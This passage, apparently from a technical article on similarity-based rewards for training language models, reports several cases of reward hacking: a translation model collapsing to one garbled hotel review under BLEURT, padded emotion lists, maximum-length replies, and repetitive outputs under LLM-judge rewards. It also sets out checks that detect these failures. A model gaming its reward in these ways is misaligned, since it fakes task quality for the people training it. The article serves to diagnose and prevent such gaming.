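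Word overlap has a related weakness when the answer is a chain of reasoning. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward for medical reasoning that counts the distinct tokens shared by the policy's reasoning and the reference's, then divides by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. The policy earns credit for naming the right conditions and mechanisms, but the reward does not check how they connect. "The drug blocks the enzyme" and "the enzyme blocks the drug" contain the same tokens, so they would get identical scores. This reward worked less well than one that checked the policy's reasoning against paths in a graph of medical facts.

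### Right answers that look different

When a correct paraphrase scores below its group's average, training makes the model less likely to produce it. This harm is hard to measure in chat, because a low-scoring answer may be a good paraphrase or may be worse than the reference. An experiment from September 2026 avoids this ambiguity by using a task in which the reference is correct by definition.

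In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues tried to turn a language model's activations back into text. An activation is a vector of numbers inside the network, and the aim was to find out what information it holds. The test of BERTScore went as follows:

1. The language model Qwen3-4B read a text of up to 64 tokens, and a program saved the activation of the last token at layer 27.
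2. An inverter, built from another copy of Qwen3-4B, received only that vector and learned to reproduce the original text by supervised training.
3. The trained inverter wrote eight reconstructions of each text in a training set.
4. A program scored the reconstructions and paired the best with the worst. It did not allow highly repetitive texts as the best, or texts that matched fewer of the original's names and numbers than the worst.
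5. The inverter trained on about 18,000 of these pairs with one round of DPO.

The researchers repeated the last two steps with three rewards. One was BERTScore's $F_1$ against the original text. For the other two, Qwen3-32B read only the reconstruction and answered a question about the original. The question was about the overall meaning for the gist reward and usually about a specific fact for the detail reward. Qwen3-32B then graded the answer against the original from 0 to 4, and the researchers rescaled the grade to between 0 and 1.

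The table gives results on 1,560 new texts. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token runs are repeats.

| Pairs chosen by | BERTScore | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% |

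Training the inverter on BERTScore barely changed any of its scores, including BERTScore itself. The drops of 0.007 in gist and 0.003 in detail are too small to count as harm, since the gains varied by about 0.01 when Zhao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with five random seeds. BERTScore never rose, so the inverter did not exploit it. Supervised training had probably already taught the inverter most of what BERTScore could reward, since both push the output towards the original's wording.

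Training on the gist or detail reward raised both measures of content and lowered BERTScore. To see how this can happen, suppose the original says that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony for film directors in March 2002. A reconstruction that changes only the host's name would stay very close in wording. A loose paraphrase with the right host would get a lower BERTScore, but a reader could answer more questions correctly from it.

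Some of BERTScore's fall reflects a real loss, however. Gist training also lowered the $F_1$ for matching names and numbers between the two texts, from 0.232 to 0.201. The evaluation also favours the judge-based rewards, because Qwen3-32B supplied both the rewards and the final grades. Its grades agreed well with those of GPT-4.1 mini, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but the inverter could still have learned to suit Qwen3-32B. The result is strong evidence that BERTScore was a poor way to choose pairs for this task, but it is less informative about chatbots, which write longer answers and often start from a weaker model.

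### Text that suits the metric

The simplest way to optimize strongly for a metric is to sample many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. When Stiennon and colleagues chose summaries this way, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE than with reward models.

Selecting for high scores can reward errors in the metric as well as good writing. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any increase in score reflects better quality. That alone would slow improvement but not stop it. Improvement stops when the highest scores come mainly from features that people do not value, such as chance word matches with the reference. The fragmented summaries that Paulus and colleagues got from training on ROUGE alone are an extreme case.

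Later studies have not settled how far this applies to current models. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) trained on ROUGE-L and raised ROUGE scores on most of nine summarisation datasets, but higher scores on the metric used for training cannot show that the summaries improved. Pappone and colleagues found that LLM judges preferred explanations from models trained on embedding similarity to those from models trained on ROUGE-L, which suggests that a better metric helps. Chang and colleagues provide the closest recent parallel. In their experiments, a larger training set slightly lowered the BLEU policy's score but raised the reward-model policy's. This is consistent with performance peaking earlier under BLEU, but the added prompts were also easier.

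Newer metrics can fail more severely than ROUGE. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first gave translation models supervised training, then used minimum risk training to optimize for six metrics, one at a time, with 12 candidate translations per sentence.

When trained with BLEURT as the reward, the English-to-German model began to translate very different sentences as the same garbled hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff. Two versions, differing only in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT even when the reference was just "123". BLEURT scores rose by 15% during training, while BLEU fell to zero. Training on BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given another, produced translations that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

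Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review partly to the translation data, which contained many similar reviews and so made such sentences easy to produce. BLEURT is also a neural network that scores a pair of texts, and its design does not guarantee a low score when they have nothing in common. Because BLEURT is a metric of meaning, this qualifies Gehrmann's view that such metrics reduced reward hacking.

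BERTScore did not have this problem. Its formula requires a match for each token, so one stock sentence cannot score well against every reference. Training on it for English-to-German translation raised BLEU by 0.7% and COMET, another neural metric, by 4.6%. But BERTScore rose by only 0.7% and peaked after 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. As in the activation experiment, supervised training seems to have left little for training on BERTScore to improve, so the optimization may never have been strong enough to expose the metric's weaknesses.

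Combining BLEURT with BERTScore prevented the collapse. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the translations, which is 11.55 bits when all 3,003 are different. Entropy was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 bits with the combination. Adding the supervised loss at roughly equal weight also kept training stable.

Padding is a more ordinary problem. It arises whenever extra words can raise the reward but not lower it, as in the keyword-matching collapse described earlier. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports another example, from a model that names the emotions in a video. Its reward ignored synonyms, so listing more emotion words improved the chance of a match without lowering the reward, and the model wrote long lists. The paper addresses this by multiplying the reward by a penalty when the list is longer than the reference. It proposes three versions of the penalty, which equal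 0.25, 0.5 or 0.61 for a list of six words and a reference of three.

Penalising length or using $F_1$ does not necessarily stop repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to criticise pairs of answers and rewarded it for making the same points as human critics, as judged by an LLM. The model wrote too many criticisms when the reward was recall, and with $F_1$ it could still raise its score by repeating identical ones.

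*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) keeps repetition from earning extra credit by counting each part of the reference only once. It compares the steps of an agent's failed attempt with those of a successful one. A step earns credit only if it is similar enough to a reference step that comes after all the reference steps already matched. If an agent runs the same search five times, only the first can earn credit for matching the reference's search. This is stricter than Jin and Gildea's one-to-one alignment because it also enforces order, so it suits tasks with a fixed sequence of steps better than essays.

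### Good imitations of poor references

Poor references do harm even when the metric measures similarity perfectly. Stiennon and colleagues trained models on Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Labelers gave these summaries full marks for overall quality only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for those from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback. Labelers also rated the reference summaries for CNN and Daily Mail articles lower than the articles' first three sentences.

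In one of the paper's examples, a young man asks for advice about his first ever date and says he is nervous and excited. His own summary, which serves as the reference, calls it a "First date after 3 years in a relationship" and says he is "terrified". The summary from the model trained on human feedback correctly says that it is his first ever date and that he is a bit nervous and excited. A supervised model's summary omits both facts but is closer to the reference's wording. ROUGE-L's $F_1$ is 0.43 for the supervised summary and 0.33 for the human-feedback summary, so training on ROUGE-L would favour the less informative one.

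BERTScore would probably give more credit for "nervous" as a match for "terrified", but it would still reward the policy for writing "terrified". Comparing the output with this reference cannot show that the post says something else. A trainer can avoid the problem by checking references against the source or by removing prompts on which the policy already does better than the reference.

### Reward models and LLM judges get hacked too

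A defender of similarity rewards can reply that the alternatives have the same problem. Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favoured long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training can greatly amplify such a bias, as in the 710-word answers described earlier.

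LLM judges also have weaknesses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a story-writing policy on a judge's rubric scores. The policy's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and stray symbols appeared in its text. Another method, which compared stories in pairs and made the rubrics harder over time, lowered the repetition score to 7.5.

The judge-based reward in the activation experiment had a similar side effect when training continued. Zhao and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on an inverter built from Mistral-Small-24B, with a reward that combined gist, detail and matching names and numbers. The average of the gist and detail scores rose from 0.473 to 0.587, but the share of repetitive outputs went from 0.3% to 55.5%. A repetitive text can still contain the answers to the judge's questions, so repetition would do little to lower its score.

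Four rounds of the same training also made a Llama inverter worse at details that the questions rarely covered. On summaries of patient notes, its accuracy in identifying the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, which is no better than answering without any text.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare such failures in the most detail in *Echo-N1*, where they trained a companion chatbot. They first had an LLM judge whether each reply sounded human, and the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. They then trained their own judge, which saw each reply without the conversation. It classified about 91% of test replies correctly, but when it was used as the reward, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. A judge that also saw the conversation was usable, although it did far worse on deliberately difficult examples.

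Zhang, Sun and colleagues had more trouble with WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters. It chose the better reply in 98% of test pairs, but within a few steps of training the policy was writing replies of the maximum length. The researchers then rewarded each reply by WorldPM's estimated probability that it was better than a fixed, high-quality reference reply. With the reference, reward hacking began after about 4,000 samples instead of about 3,000.

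This delay might look like support for BERTScore, since both methods use a reference, but WorldPM does not measure similarity. Applying the logistic function $\sigma$, as in the usual loss for training reward models, would give

$$r = \sigma\big(s(x,y) - s(x,z)\big),$$

where $s$ is the model's score for a reply, $y$ is the policy's reply and $z$ is the reference. A copy of the reference earns 0.5 and a better reply earns more. With BERTScore, a copy earns the maximum, and a better reply loses reward for being different.

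If WorldPM used this formula, the reference could not change the order of the replies to a prompt, because $s(x,z)$ is the same for all of them. The delay would have to come from the shape of $\sigma$, which flattens at high scores. Replies that score 2 and 4 points above the reference earn rewards of 0.88 and 0.98, so the extra 2 points add little. The experiment suggests that a bounded comparison can slow reward hacking, though here it did not prevent it.

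Other evidence shows more directly that references help. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked language models whether 49 criticisms of chatbot answers were sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged the criticisms directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critic's. GPT-5 mini went from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, and language models made the comparisons, so they could recognise the same point in different words.

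*STAR* (2026) rewards small tool-calling models by comparing each call with a reference action, using ROUGE-L for the arguments. In one case, the model made a correctly written call when it should have answered directly. Another reward gave the call full marks, but comparison with the reference gave it zero. Tool calls are short and have a fixed structure, so correct ones vary much less than good chat responses do.

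Every reward has weaknesses a policy can exploit, but the rewards are not equally useful. In the activation experiment, one round of judge-based training improved the content substantially but slightly increased repetition, while one round with BERTScore avoided the added repetition but improved nothing.

### Checks before and during training

Before training, a trainer can alter some answers and see whether the metric ranks them sensibly. Suppose the reference is "Renew the passport at least six weeks before you travel". The table gives the ROUGE-L $F_1$ score of five altered versions.

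| Altered answer | Quality | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Before a trip, allow a minimum of a month and a half for a new passport" | correct | 0.08 |
| "Renew the passport at least two weeks before you travel" | wrong | 0.90 |
| "Renew the passport before you travel" | incomplete | 0.75 |
| "Renew the passport at least six weeks before you travel before you travel" | repetitive | 0.87 |
| "It is important to plan ahead and check the official guidance" | useless | 0.10 |

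The correct paraphrase scores lowest. One example is weak evidence, but with 100 or more prompts the trainer can count how often the paraphrase outscores each kind of bad answer. The comparison should stay within a prompt, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. The paraphrases should vary in wording, since ones close to the reference make a metric look better than it is.

*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) tests text-similarity metrics on models that predict what a software agent will see next. When the researchers removed the detail that the agent's decision depended on, BERTScore and ROUGE-L ranked the altered texts in the wrong order. LLM judges that compared only the content also failed, so a judge needs the same test before it replaces a similarity metric in training.

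Altered answers may not resemble the ones a policy writes, so the trainer should also grade some of the policy's own answers and compare the grades with the metric's scores. How well the two agree can depend on the task. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that embedding similarity rose with coverage and consistency on commercial law, but had almost no relation to either on a harder set of tax rulings. They made this comparison after training, but a trainer could make it beforehand with a few hundred answers from the starting model.

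During training, the trainer needs a measure of correctness that is not part of the reward. For factual prompts, this can be a set of questions with known answers. For summaries, another model can answer questions from the summary alone, as in the activation experiment. The grader should differ from any model used in the reward. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained model, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, tend to move together, so one is a poor check on the other. If the reward rises while correctness falls, the trainer can return to an earlier checkpoint. If neither changes, the policy is probably learning nothing from the reward.

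Length and repetition are cheap to track at every step. Useful figures for length are the average compared with the references' and the share of answers that reach the maximum. For repetition within an answer, Zhao and colleagues use

$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{U}{M},$$

where $M$ is the number of four-token runs in the answer and $U$ is the number of different ones. An answer with 40 runs, 18 of them different, has a repetition of 0.55, which is above their limit of 0.5. This measure would miss a stock answer that the policy gives to many prompts, so the trainer should also count identical answers across prompts. Ignoring capitals in that count would have merged the two versions of the hotel review.

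People still need to compare answers themselves because automatic checks can make the same mistakes as the reward. Before training, they can compare the references with the starting model's answers without knowing which is which. If they often prefer the model's answers, the references are too poor to imitate. Later, they can compare several checkpoints of the trained model with the starting model, since quality may rise and then fall.

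With 200 comparisons, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about seven points, so a large change is detectable but a small one is not. Individual judgements are also noisy, and the researchers who judged the Reddit summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Comparisons also need to account for answer length. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, the rate at which people preferred their models' summaries to the references fell by about five points.
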